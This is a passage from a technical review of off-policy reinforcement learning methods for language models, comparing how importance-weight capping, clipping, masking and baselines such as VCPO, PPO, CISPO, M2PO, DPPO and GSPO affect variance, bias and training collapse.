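| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.18 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 0.5 each | 0 | −0.125 each | −0.48 each |

The optimal baseline removes nearly all of the dominant response's contribution to the gradient, partly because of a flaw in the batch formula. The derivation treats b as a constant, but in the batch formula each response's reward affects its own baseline. GRPO's group mean has the same problem, but with 16 responses it shrinks the gradient by only a sixteenth. Here, the first response supplies 96% of b*, so subtracting b* cancels most of that response's reward. If the exact gradient depends mostly on a rare response with a large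 weight, this formula can suppress that response's contribution.

Capping the weights also makes the average gradient depend on the baseline, because the average of wg is zero only when the weights are exact. *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* analyses a simple off-policy version of REINFORCE in which the baseline affects what the model learns. It proves that the policy improves if the baseline is no higher than the expected reward, and it finds that off-policy training benefits from relying more on high-reward responses than on low-reward ones. A minimum-variance baseline can exceed that limit, and in the example it is almost four times the mean reward.

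Computing b* requires the gradient length of every response. The obvious method would be to compute all gradients once to find b* and again to make the update, which would double the work. Huang and colleagues avoid this by splitting the gradient into two sums:

(1/B) × ( Σ wᵢRᵢgᵢ − b Σ wᵢgᵢ )

where B is the number of responses. The software accumulates both sums in a single pass and combines them once it knows b. For the 7-billion-parameter model with 8,192-token sequences, this made each step 19% slower and used 14% more memory.

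### Results against synchronous training

Huang and colleagues compared VCPO with synchronous training, which alternates between generating responses and updating the model and has a lag of 0. All the runs below used Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 1.6% on Countdown, 40.2% on MATH-500 and 5.3% on AIME 2025 before training.

| Task | Method | Maximum lag | Updates | Accuracy | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
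| Countdown | Synchronous | 0 | 400 | 38.4% | 143.2 |
| Countdown | VCPO | 10 | 400 | 41.9% | 89.6 |
| MATH-500 | Synchronous | 0 | 400 | 72.0% | 134.4 |
| MATH-500 | VCPO | 10 | 400 | 71.6% | 92.8 |
| AIME 2025, with tools | Synchronous | 0 | 300 | 26.7% | 420.2 |
| AIME 2025, with tools | VCPO | 2 | 220 | 27.8% | 168.9 |

For AIME 2025, the model could call tools up to five times per response. Each batch had 2,048 responses, and all computation ran on four B200 processors. VCPO matched the best synchronous accuracy in about 42 hours instead of 105, the 2.5-fold speedup that the paper highlights. Synchronous training took about 1.8 times as much computing time per update, and it ran for 300 updates, while VCPO stopped at 220. With capped weights alone, the run collapsed after a brief spike in the size of the gradient.

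Accuracy did not fall in these results, but there are too few of them to establish that it improved. The paper's table doesn't report the spread across repeated runs, and a difference of 1.1 points on AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, amounts to a third of a problem.

The largest saving came at a lag of only 2, which Huang and colleagues chose because long responses with tool calls are harder to train on. In a separate test with a maximum lag of 128, Qwen2.5-7B trained stably and matched the synchronous run. In a run of 400 updates, a response with that lag would come from a model nearly a third of the run earlier. The gain in speed levelled off at a lag of 10, so the extra lag had no practical benefit.

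The GSM8K experiments were a harder test in other ways. They used batches of only 64 responses, a lag of 12, and older A6000 processors, on which earlier researchers had seen collapses even without policy lag. VCPO matched synchronous training, while most of the alternatives, including capping, masking and GSPO, collapsed. A small KL penalty for moving away from a reference model didn't prevent collapse and lowered the peak accuracy.

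All these models are dense and have at most 7 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues leave much longer agent tasks to future work, along with mixture-of-experts models and 8-bit inference, which both increase the mismatch.

### Lowering the variance of on-policy data

Gradients can be noisy even when every weight is 1. Li and colleagues, whose *The Optimal Token Baseline* appeared at the same 2026 conference as *Stable Asynchrony*, address this with a separate baseline for each token position:

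bₜ = Σᵢ Wᵢₜ Rᵢ / Σᵢ Wᵢₜ

The sums run over the responses to one prompt, and Wᵢₜ is the total squared gradient length of the first t tokens of response i. Responses with more accumulated noise influence the baseline more. The formula is optimal only under simplifying assumptions, including that the gradients of different tokens in a response point in similar directions.

Measuring the gradient of every token would be too slow, so the method estimates its squared length from the token probabilities:

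1 − 2π(yₜ | hₜ) + Σ_v π(v | hₜ)²

For an even choice between two tokens, this value is 0.5. It falls to 0.0002 if the model gave the generated token a probability of 0.99 and one other token the remaining 0.01, so near-certain tokens contribute almost nothing.

The Optimal Token Baseline stayed stable in the on-policy runs where other methods, including GRPO, collapsed. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B-Base peaked at 30.3% when trained with this baseline, compared with 25.3% under GRPO. Using a Python tool, Qwen2.5-7B reached 28.1%, compared with 18.5% under GRPO and 26.7% under SimpleTIR, which discards invalid tool-use responses. Four responses per prompt worked about as well as 32 and used 66–68% fewer tokens in total.

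In a comparison by Huang and colleagues on MATH-500 at a lag of 10, training with the Optimal Token Baseline eventually collapsed, while training with their off-policy baseline stayed stable even without the adjusted learning rate. They attribute the collapse to estimating gradient lengths from token probabilities, because these estimates tracked the true lengths poorly in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. But the standard Optimal Token Baseline also ignores the importance weights, and the comparison doesn't separate the two possible causes. Li and colleagues derive a version that includes capped token ratios, but all their experiments are on-policy.

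### Is a low ESS a cause or a symptom?

*Stable Asynchrony* describes falling ESS as "a reliable leading indicator of training collapse" in its conference summary. The evidence is a handful of runs, with no count of false alarms or measurement of how early the warning comes. Other work favours different signals. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) reports that training–inference mismatch is often the earliest sign. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, emphasises entropy most, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible tokens. The guide gives the usual warning time as 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly falls.

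Even if ESS always falls first, it may not be the cause. Under the log-normal approximation, the KL divergence for a whole response is s²/2, and the ESS ratio also depends only on s², so the two change together.

| s² | ESS ratio | KL divergence of a response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 82% | 0.1 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 14% | 1 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5 |
| 20 | 0.0000002% | 10 |

The effective sample size (ESS) falls almost to its minimum while the KL divergence is still small. In a batch of 512, the measured ratio of ESS to batch size can't go below 0.2%, so it soon stops changing, while the KL divergence can keep rising. On a chart, the ESS would seem to collapse before the divergence spiked, although both reflect the policies moving apart.

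Experiments that change one part of the method are better evidence. On MATH-500 at a lag of 10, adding either the learning-rate rule or the off-policy baseline to capped weights made training more stable and improved accuracy, and adding both worked best. The baseline result is stronger evidence that variance matters, because the baseline targets variance without changing the learning rate. However, with capped weights the baseline also changes the average gradient, so the improvement may not come entirely from lower variance.

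The learning-rate result is harder to interpret. Training with capped weights and a fixed learning rate of 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the usual rate, also prevented the severe collapse and kept the ESS about as high as with VCPO, although the model learned more slowly and ended less accurate. Smaller steps keep the policies closer together, which raises the ESS, so a low ESS is at least partly a result of large steps. Smaller steps would also help if the problem were a bias that grows as the policies move apart. Huang and colleagues did not test VCPO's sequence of learning rates in shuffled order, which would have been a useful control because the small steps would no longer have coincided with low ESS.

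Lowering the learning rate can also delay a collapse without preventing it. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, sending new weights to the inference software every 8, 16 or 32 updates. Among the runs that failed, the time to collapse was inversely proportional to the learning rate: 32 updates at 10⁻⁶ and 320 at 10⁻⁷. Training stayed stable only below a certain learning rate, which was lower when the interval between weight transfers was longer. A run of 400 updates may therefore be too short to show that training at a low rate is stable.

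This doubt applies less to VCPO. Its ESS stayed high, so its learning rate must have stayed fairly close to 10⁻⁶, and all of Song and colleagues' runs at that rate collapsed within 64 updates. The comparison is rough, though, because those runs used plain GRPO.

The on-policy results of Li and colleagues support the idea that gradient variance in general can cause collapse. In their runs, a lower-variance baseline prevented collapse and kept the divergence between the training and inference software low, which suggests that noisy updates can increase that divergence as well as result from it. But these runs had no policy lag, so stale responses with large weights can't have caused the collapse.

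A more direct test is to control the ESS itself. *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (Mohajer Hamidi, Behdin and colleagues, 2026) raises every sequence weight to a power α between 0 and 1, choosing for each prompt the largest α that keeps the ESS above a target. Taking square roots (α = 0.5) of the eight weights in the earlier batch raises their ESS from 2.7 to 5.5.

At a lag of 32, with three runs per method, TETPO trained without collapsing and averaged 44.4% over five mathematics benchmarks with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, compared with 42.3% for the best competing method. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the averages were 18.5% and 16.2%. These results fit the view that concentrated weights harm training, but lowering α also makes the weights correct towards a policy between μ and π instead of π itself, so a higher ESS comes with a different bias. Mohajer Hamidi and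 colleagues did not include VCPO in the comparison.

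## What do clipping, capping and masking tokens gain and cost?

Weighting each token by its own ratio keeps the sequence weight out of the gradient. But a single token ratio can still be very large, and repeated updates can carry π far from μ, so nearly every method also limits the token ratios. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, write many of these methods as one formula, in which each token contributes

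m × min(ρ, C) × A × ∇log π(yₜ | hₜ)

Here ρ is the token ratio, A is the advantage, C is a cap on the weight, and m is a mask equal to 0 or 1. A mask of 0 removes a token's gradient, while a cap only shrinks it. Caps and masks can also act on the weight of a whole response, but the rules below apply them to each token separately.

Two tokens from the same paper show how the rules differ. After generation, a rare token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, a ratio of 100, and a common token's falls from 0.99 to 0.80, a ratio of 0.81. The rare token's ratio is far more extreme, but its probability changes by only 0.0099, compared with 0.19 for the common token.

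### PPO clipping

With ε = 0.2, PPO's objective gives each token the following weight.

| Advantage | ρ below 0.8 | ρ from 0.8 to 1.2 | ρ above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | ρ | ρ | 0 |
| Negative | 0 | ρ | ρ |

PPO removes the gradient only where the update would move π further from μ. When the advantage is negative and the ratio is above 1.2, the update moves π back towards μ, so PPO does not limit the weight. In a response with an advantage of −1, the rare token would count as much as 100 ordinary tokens. Implementations usually add a second limit, called dual clipping, to prevent this (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit*).

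Because the mask depends on the sign of the advantage, it biases updates to pull π back towards μ. Suppose a token with a ratio of 1.5 appears equally often in responses with advantages of +1 and −1. Its contributions should cancel, but PPO drops the positive ones, so the average update lowers the token's probability. At a ratio of 0.7, PPO drops the negative ones and the average update raises the probability. This bias helps stability but can undo part of what the model learned from earlier updates.

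The limits mostly affect rare tokens. Since no probability can exceed 1, a token with a probability above 0.83 under μ cannot reach a ratio of 1.2, while a token with a probability of 0.0001 reaches it by rising to 0.00012. When Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the tokens that lost their gradient typically had a probability below 0.15 under μ. Removing the limits for tokens with a probability below 0.1 made the reward rise faster.

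They also list the tokens that lost their gradient most often in a 4-billion-parameter model. The lists include digits, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since", and they take this as a sign that clipping hinders reasoning. But "the" and the comma are also near the top. The lists are weak evidence because they aren't compared with how often each token occurs.

Tighter limits may not reduce the mismatch between the training and inference software. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* found that this mismatch grew faster in mixture-of-experts runs with stronger token clipping. GSPO, which clips whole responses, did not show this growth. But GSPO also uses different importance weights from GRPO, so the comparison is only indirect evidence that token clipping causes the growth.

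### DAPO and CISPO

DAPO raises PPO's upper clipping limit, which applies to positive advantages, and leaves the lower limit unchanged. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 1.28 and 0.8 as typical values. A token with a probability of 0.01 can then rise to 0.0128 instead of 0.012 before it loses its gradient. Inside the limits, DAPO uses the same weights as PPO. Clipping also introduces the same kind of bias, but for tokens that are becoming more likely, the bias begins at a slightly higher probability ratio.

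Raising the upper clipping limit is meant to let rare but useful tokens become more likely. Qi and colleagues tested this by removing the upper and lower limits, separately and together, for tokens with a probability below 0.1. Without the upper limit, entropy stayed high but learning was hardly faster. Without the lower limit, learning was much faster at first, but the reward later fell as entropy collapsed. Removing both worked best. The upper limit was therefore not the main obstacle to faster learning in this small model. A higher upper limit also does not stop stale data from reducing accuracy. In a trial of selective importance sampling by Li and colleagues, accuracy fell with both DAPO, which uses the higher limit, and GRPO as updates per batch rose from 4 to 16.

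CISPO, which MiniMax introduced with its M1 model, has no mask. The weight is min(ρ, C) whatever the sign of the advantage, so every token keeps some gradient. The bias is easy to describe because

μ × min(π/μ, C) = min(π, Cμ)

Capping the weight π/μ at C makes a token count as if its probability under π were at most Cμ. With C = 3, the rare token, which has probability 0.0001 under μ, counts as if its probability under π were 0.0003 instead of 0.01. But the cap also reduces the token's contribution to the second moment of the weight from 0.0001 × 100² = 1 to 0.0001 × 3² = 0.0009.

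A cap treats positive and negative advantages alike, so it does not pull π back towards μ as PPO's mask does. If the rare token has a positive advantage, CISPO keeps raising its probability, even though the token is already 100 times as likely as before.

Qi and colleagues compared capped and uncapped token ratios on 1,460 mathematics problems that their 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve, so a stable method should approach 100% training accuracy. They made four updates per batch. Training with uncapped ratios collapsed as the mismatch between training and inference grew, and training with a cap of 3 collapsed sooner. The researchers suspect that the cap harms learning by shrinking the gradient of rare tokens.

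A cap is not always harmful, though. In their larger experiments, they capped the weights at 5 for every method, including their own. Training with the same cap was stable in Zheng, Lin and colleagues' runs with one update per batch. The difference may come from the lower cap, the model or the number of updates.

### Limits on the mismatch alone

Token-level truncated importance sampling (TIS), which Feng Yao and colleagues proposed in a 2025 blog post, caps only the part of the ratio that comes from training–inference mismatch. The weight is

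min(π_old/μ, C) × (π/π_old)

and PPO's limits apply to the second factor. As before, π_old is the probability that the training software computes before the updates.

IcePop masks the same factor instead of capping it. *Every Step Evolves*, the Ling Team's 2025 report on the trillion-parameter model Ring-1T, defines the weight for a mismatch ratio k as

k if 0.5 ≤ k ≤ 5, and 0 otherwise

This again multiplies PPO's clipped term. If the inference software gave a token a probability of 0.01 and the training software gives it 0.06, the correct weight is 6. TIS with a cap of 2 reduces that weight to 2, while IcePop removes the token from the update.

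*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared which tokens TIS and IcePop affect. Early in training, each affected less than 1% of tokens. TIS, with a cap of 2, mostly reduced the weight of tokens that were unlikely under μ. IcePop mainly removed tokens with ratios below 0.5.

Removing tokens with such small ratios can reduce the variance of the weights only slightly, because the square of a ratio below 0.5 is less than 0.25. The Ling Team instead argues that these tokens give unreliable gradients. It proves that, under certain conditions, the KL divergence between the two programs grows by at least a fixed percentage with each update, and it treats the most mismatched tokens as noise that contributes to this growth. The drawback is that the model learns nothing from tokens to which the programs assign very different probabilities, even if those tokens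 determine whether the answer is correct.

The Ling Team trained Ring-1T this way on responses of up to 65,536 tokens, so the rule is practical at a very large scale. Implementations differ in how they average over tokens, which affects the tokens that remain after masking. The Ring-1T formula divides the sum over each response's tokens by the response's full length, so masking makes the response's total gradient smaller. *HunyuanOCR-1.5* (2026), a report on a text-recognition model, divides by the number of tokens that pass the mask, which gives each remaining token more influence, and skips the update if none pass.

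### M2PO's limit for a whole batch

Fixed limits remove more tokens as the data get older. Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Prosperity before Collapse*, trained on responses at least 256 updates old. Without any clipping, the models at first learned much faster than with GRPO, sometimes as fast as on fresh data, and then collapsed. In 90 million tokens from one of the clipped runs, tokens with ratios further from 1 were at positions with higher entropy, where the model was less certain what to write next. Zheng and colleagues conclude that clipping removes much of the useful signal along with the dangerous updates.

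Their method, M2PO, sets a limit for the batch instead of for each token. It measures

M₂ = average of (log ρ)²

over the tokens that PPO could clip, which are those with a positive advantage and a ratio above 1, or a negative advantage and a ratio below 1. If M₂ is above 0.04, M2PO masks the token with the largest value and recalculates, and repeats this until M₂ is at or below the limit. All other tokens keep their full ratio. Squaring prevents positive and negative log-ratios from cancelling, which can make an estimated KL divergence look small when many ratios are far from 1.

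M2PO limits M₂, the second moment of the log-ratio, rather than the second moment of the weight itself. If every ratio lies between 1/R and R, χ² is at most R² × M₂. With M₂ = 0.04, that bound is 0.09 for R = 1.5 but 400 for R = 100. Even if χ² were only 0.04 at every token, the sequence weight would have a second moment of about 10¹⁷ over 1,000 tokens. M2PO therefore controls outliers among token ratios, but it does not keep the policies close enough for the exact sequence weight to be usable.

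Averages over eight mathematics benchmarks suggest that it recovers most of what GRPO loses on old data.

| Model | GRPO, fresh data | GRPO, lag of 256 | M2PO, lag of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.2% | 22.5% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.3% | 45.7% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-Base-1.7B | 33.0% | 30.4% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-Base-4B | 50.7% | 40.1% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3-Base-8B | 53.6% | 46.7% | 55.1% |
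| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.6% | 47.0% | 52.6% |

On the 32-billion-parameter model, GRPO clipped 1.22% of tokens and M2PO clipped 0.06%. "Fresh data" here means data 0 to 3 updates old, because each batch was used for four updates. The table has no M2PO run on fresh data, so it doesn't show how much accuracy M2PO loses when it trains on stale data. The researchers chose each run's best checkpoint by its score on the same eight benchmarks, which makes all the results somewhat optimistic.

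On the Llama model at the same lag, most of four other methods, including CISPO, broke down early. GSPO stayed stable but scored about as low as GRPO.

*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) also reports that widening the clipping range from 0.8–1.2 to 0–5 restored strong early learning on stale data, but training later collapsed. The paper traces the collapse to tokens with low ratios and negative advantages. It finds that the damaging updates come from the tokens after these, so masking only the low-ratio tokens would leave those updates in place.

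### DPPO's limit on probability

DPPO, the method of Qi and colleagues, limits how much the next-token distribution changes after a prefix. The total variation distance between the two policies at that prefix is half the average of |ρ − 1| under μ. PPO tests |ρ − 1| only for the one token that μ generated, which is a very noisy estimate of this average. DPPO instead tests a divergence D, and masks a token only if D exceeds a threshold δ and the update would move the token's ratio further from 1.

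Storing the full distributions for every token would take too much memory. The simplest version therefore groups all tokens except the generated one, and the distance becomes

D = |μ(yₜ | hₜ) − π(yₜ | hₜ)|

D never exceeds the true distance, but it can miss large changes. For example, D is 0 if the generated token keeps its probability while two other tokens swap theirs. Even so, a version that tracks the 20 most likely tokens performed about the same. A third version uses the KL divergence between the same two groups.

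The table shows the weight each rule gives to the rare and common tokens. The TIS and IcePop weights are for the case where the entire change comes from training–inference mismatch. If the change came from updates, both rules would give the same weights as PPO.

| Rule | Rare, A > 0 | Rare, A < 0 | Common, A > 0 | Common, A < 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token ratio without limits | 100 | 100 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
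| PPO, 0.8 to 1.2 | 0 | 100 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| DAPO, 0.8 to 1.28 | 0 | 100 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| CISPO, cap of 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| TIS, cap of 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| IcePop, 0.5 to 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| M2PO, limit of 0.04 | 0 or 100 | 100 | 0.81 | 0 or 0.81 |
| DPPO, distance of 0.15 | 100 | 100 | 0.81 | 0 |
| DPPO, distance of 0.2 | 100 | 100 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| DPPO, KL divergence of 0.05 | 100 | 100 | 0.81 | 0 |

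Whether M2PO masks the rare token depends on the rest of the batch. The token's squared log-ratio is 21.2, but among 10,000 tokens with an average of 0.01, it raises M₂ only to about 0.012, so M2PO would keep it at its full weight of 100. DPPO also keeps it at 100 unless there is a separate cap, so neither rule reliably limits the variance from a single token.

Qi and colleagues used the distance of 0.15 in their small stability test and 0.2 in four of their five larger experiments. At 0.2, DPPO keeps the common token, even though they give a fall from 0.99 to 0.80 as an example of a dangerous change. Whenever a token's probability changes by more than 0.2, its ratio falls outside the range 0.8 to 1.2. PPO with ε = 0.2 therefore masks every token that this version of DPPO masks, and many more.

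The five larger experiments used models with 8 and 30 billion parameters and compared DPPO with CISPO and with GRPO using limits of 0.8 and 1.27. DPPO learned faster and ended with better results in all of them. In the runs with a threshold of 0.2, its advantage over GRPO must come almost entirely from the rare tokens it keeps, not from stricter control of common ones.

A further test compared masks to find the smallest one that prevents collapse. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, blocking only tokens with negative advantages whose probability had fallen by at least 0.5 prevented collapse. These tokens made up at most 0.5% of updates. With a threshold of 0.8, the model still collapsed. PPO also blocks all of these tokens if its limits are centred on μ, but GRPO with such limits collapsed in one of the five larger experiments, so this mask is not always enough.

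### Which policy should the limits be centred on?

With old data, a token can be outside the limits before the current update begins. Suppose μ gave a token a probability of 0.40 and training has since raised it to 0.52. The ratio is already 1.3, so the token contributes no gradient in PPO if its advantage is positive.

Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *AReaL*, an asynchronous training system, avoid this with a decoupled objective:

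(π_prox/μ) × min( (π/π_prox) A , clip(π/π_prox, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

The proximal policy π_prox is a recent version of the model, and the clipping range is centred on it instead of on μ. The first factor corrects for the policy that generated the data. In the example, π_prox gives the token a probability of 0.52, so the token starts with a clipping ratio of 1 and a total weight of 1.3. It loses its gradient only when its probability rises above 0.624. For tokens inside the limits, the two factors multiply to π/μ, the same weight as in PPO, so decoupling changes only which tokens lose their gradient.

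Fu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 250 steps with different staleness limits. They count staleness in training steps, each of which includes several updates, so the policy lag measured in updates is larger than the values shown. The average covers AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023 and MATH-500.

| Maximum staleness | AIME 2024, PPO | AIME 2024, decoupled | Average, PPO | Average, decoupled |
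|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.0% | – | 62.1% | – |
| 1 | 41.8% | 42.1% | 61.4% | 62.3% |
| 2 | 40.0% | 41.8% | 61.0% | 62.1% |
| 4 | 23.3% | 42.2% | 43.0% | 62.2% |
| 8 | 35.7% | 41.0% | 58.1% | 61.1% |
| 16 | 35.8% | 38.7% | 57.0% | 60.9% |
| No limit | 34.0% | 36.9% | 56.9% | 59.0% |

The decoupled objective kept the average score within about one point of the zero-staleness run up to a staleness of 8. It helped less on AIME 2024 when staleness was 16 or unlimited. PPO did worse at a staleness of 4 than at 8 or 16, and its AIME 2024 score at 4 was below the model's 29.3% before training, so that run probably failed for reasons beyond staleness. Excluding that run, the decoupled objective raised the average score by 0.8 to 3.9 points over PPO.

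Qi and colleagues concluded the opposite about where to centre the limits. When they moved the centre of their own method from μ to probabilities recomputed by the training software, a stable run collapsed. Their data were at most three updates old, so much of the difference between the two centres came from training–inference mismatch. In the earlier example, the inference software gave a token a probability of 0.40 and the training software gave it 0.32. Limits centred on 0.32 let the probability fall to 0.256, 36% below μ, before PPO blocks a further decrease.

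Both results could hold. Centring on a recent policy preserves useful updates when the lag is large, but it lets the mismatch with the inference software grow unchecked. AReaL's 250 steps may have been too few for that growth to matter. Zheng, Zhao and Chen tested M2PO and four other methods, including AReaL's, on the Llama model at a lag of 256 updates, and most of the four broke down early. Centring on μ also avoids recomputing old probabilities, which Qi and colleagues estimate saves about 25% of training compute.

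### Does the ratio correct a distribution or redistribute credit?

All these rules are based on the assumption that the token ratio is a correction worth preserving where possible. Wang and colleagues dispute this for methods such as GRPO, which give every token in a response the same advantage. They show that GRPO's gradient equals that of a log-likelihood objective that weights each token by mρA. Within a response, only m and ρ vary. In their view, the ratio therefore determines which tokens get credit for the result, with more going to those that have already become more likely.

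They support this with two experiments on Qwen3-4B. Setting all ratios to 1 gave about the same final accuracy as GRPO, and entropy fell more slowly. For responses with positive advantages, replacing each token's ratio with the response's average improved accuracy and also slowed the fall in entropy.

ASPO keeps PPO's mask but replaces ρ with 1/ρ for positive advantages and caps extreme values. The common token's weight rises from 0.81 to 1.24. For a token whose probability has fallen from 0.9 to 0.1, the exact token ratio is 1/9, while ASPO's weight before the cap is 9. This weight is a worse correction for off-policy data than using no ratio at all. ASPO nevertheless beat GRPO on average over six mathematics benchmarks.

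| Model | GRPO | ASPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 61.6% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.3% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 68.8% | 71.8% |

The formula alone doesn't establish the objection, because any importance-weighted policy gradient can be written as a weighted log-likelihood. A shared reward also carries information about individual tokens. If 80% of responses that choose token A after some prefix are correct, and 40% of those that choose B are, A gets more credit on average. The token ratio then corrects for how often A and B appear, as it does in the surrogate objective, which also uses a single reward per response.

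The objection is stronger for a single batch. Beyond the first few tokens, most prefixes occur only once, so there is nothing to average. Differences between token ratios then change how much each token contributes without evidence that it deserves more or less credit. The second experiment suggests that this can do harm.

But these experiments had little mismatch for the ratios to correct. Each batch was used for four updates, so the data were never more than three updates old, and the average ratio for a response was about 1.0004. Training without the ratios soon collapsed in Zheng, Lin and colleagues' runs, where the mismatch was larger. Wang and colleagues' results are good evidence that token ratios are unnecessary, and perhaps harmful, when the data are nearly on-policy. Wang and colleagues did not test ASPO on data dozens or hundreds of updates old, where many ratios are far from 1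 and inverting them would cause much larger errors.

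## Can a whole response be weighted without excessive variance?

Unlike the token rules above, the sequence weight w corrects for the whole response, but its variance can be very large. Several methods reduce this variance while keeping one weight or one decision per response. They take a root of w, cap w, drop responses with extreme values of w, or replace w with a smooth function of w. All of them add bias, and most treat long responses differently from short ones.

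### GSPO's geometric mean

Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) takes the T-th root of the sequence weight, which is the geometric mean of the token ratios:

s = w^(1/T) = exp( (1/T) Σₜ log ρₜ )

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that the correction should apply to the same unit as the reward, which is the whole response. Their method starts with w, the response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. It then computes s = w^(1/n), where n is the number of tokens in the response. Without this root, a few tokens could change w dramatically, and responses of different lengths would need different clipping limits. The method clips s as PPO clips a token ratio, so it keeps or drops a whole response.

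Taking the T-th root removes the exponential growth in variance. The variance of log w grows roughly in proportion to T, but dividing log w by T divides its variance by T², so s varies less as responses get longer. In the earlier example with 1,000 tokens and χ² = 0.01, w falls between 0.00001 and 3.3 for 95% of responses, while s falls between 0.989 and 1.001.

But s is no longer the importance weight. The table shows the exact weights for two values of s within the limits of 0.9997 and 1.0004 that Zheng, Liu and colleagues used.

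| Tokens | Exact weight if s = 1.0003 | Exact weight if s = 0.9998 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.03 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 1.35 | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 0.14 |
| 30,000 | 8,100 | 0.0025 |

GSPO gives every response in a column the same weight. *VESPO* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a response of T tokens, GSPO corrects towards a mixture proportional to μ^(1 − 1/T) × π^(1/T), which approaches μ as the response gets longer. At 1,000 tokens, the correction covers a thousandth of the distance from μ to π on a logarithmic scale.

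Since s is so close to 1, GSPO's effect must come almost entirely from the responses it drops. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) supports this on the MoE model Qwen3-30B-A3B, where training with GSPO's clipping gave nearly the same reward curve whether or not the gradient included the weight s.

GSPO can still work well in practice. Zheng, Liu and colleagues trained a model based on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with four updates per batch. GSPO reached better benchmark scores than GRPO with the same compute, although it clipped about 100 times as many tokens. Unlike GRPO, it did not need the training software to reuse recorded expert choices. Alibaba's Qwen team developed GSPO and used it for its Qwen3 models.

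They attribute the second result to the averaging in s, which makes it less sensitive to large changes at single tokens. They also suggest that GSPO could use the inference software's probabilities without recomputing them, but the published limits on s look too narrow for that. Ma and colleagues measured a mismatch in an MoE model with a KL divergence of 0.0015 per token. With that mismatch, log s would average about −0.0015 before any update, so nearly all responses would fall below the lower limit, and GSPO would drop almost every one with a negative advantage.

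### A clipping band that widens with length

The effects of fixed limits on s and w both depend on response length, but in opposite directions. Mao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Clip Your Sequences Fairly*, measured log w for 217,454 responses. Its standard deviation grew roughly as 0.0304 × √T, and its distribution was close to normal within two standard deviations, with slightly heavier tails.

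Their method, FSPO, therefore clips log w to ±c√T. With c = 0.03, the limits on w are about 0.39 and 2.6 at 1,000 tokens, and 0.05 and 20 at 10,000. The next table uses the normal approximation to estimate the share of responses outside three sets of limits. PPO's rule drops only some of these responses, because it also depends on the sign of the advantage.

| Tokens | Limits of 0.6 and 1.667 on w | Limits of ±0.0004 on log s | FSPO, c = 0.03 |
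|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 90% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 59% | 68% | 32% |
| 10,000 | 87% | 19% | 32% |

Clipping determines which response lengths the model learns from. When Mao and colleagues trained with the full sequence weight and fixed clipping limits, responses became very long and filled with padding. They suggest this may be because the limits removed most of the penalty for long wrong answers.

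FSPO's best checkpoint on Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 49.8% over three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 47.8% for the full weight with fixed limits, 47.7% for GRPO and 47.0% for GSPO. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the full weight with fixed limits did slightly better than FSPO, at 29.4% against 29.2%. Raising the fixed upper limit on w to 20 for all lengths didn't help, so FSPO's gain on the larger model probably came from scaling the limits with length and not just from loosening them.

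FSPO centres its range on zero because the measured mean of log w was close to zero. For a log-normal weight with this spread, the mean of log w at 10,000 tokens would have to be about −4.6 for the average weight to be 1. The range may therefore need a different centre in other runs, as Mao and colleagues acknowledge.

### Capping and masking whole responses

The training library verl offers two simpler limits on w. Sequence-level truncated importance sampling replaces w with min(w, C), while sequence-level masking drops any response with w above C. Li gives 2 to 10 as typical caps. He recommends capping when mismatch is moderate and masking when it is severe and the responses with the largest weights are probably garbage.

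Both limits can remove most of the correction the weight was meant to provide. In the 1,000-token example, only 1.2% of responses from μ have a weight above 8, but they account for 82% of the mean weight.

| Rule | Mean weight | Second moment | Effective size of 1,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact weight | 1 | 21,000 | 0.05 |
| Cap at 8 | 0.28 | 1.3 | 60 |
| Mask above 8 | 0.18 | 0.5 | 60 |

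The capped weight is unbiased only if no response reaches the cap, though Li's guide lists it as unbiased without that condition. Longer responses reach the cap more often when the policies differ by the same amount per token.

For long responses, Li recommends using the geometric mean s only to decide which responses to keep, typically those with s between 0.999 and 1.001. This threshold doesn't depend on length, but the exact weights of the kept responses can still vary widely, from 0.000045 to 22,000 at 10,000 tokens.

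DeepSeek-V3.2 uses a one-sided version of this mask, as Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *CARM*. It drops a response if its advantage is negative and

(1/T) Σₜ log(μ(yₜ | hₜ)/π(yₜ | hₜ)) > δ

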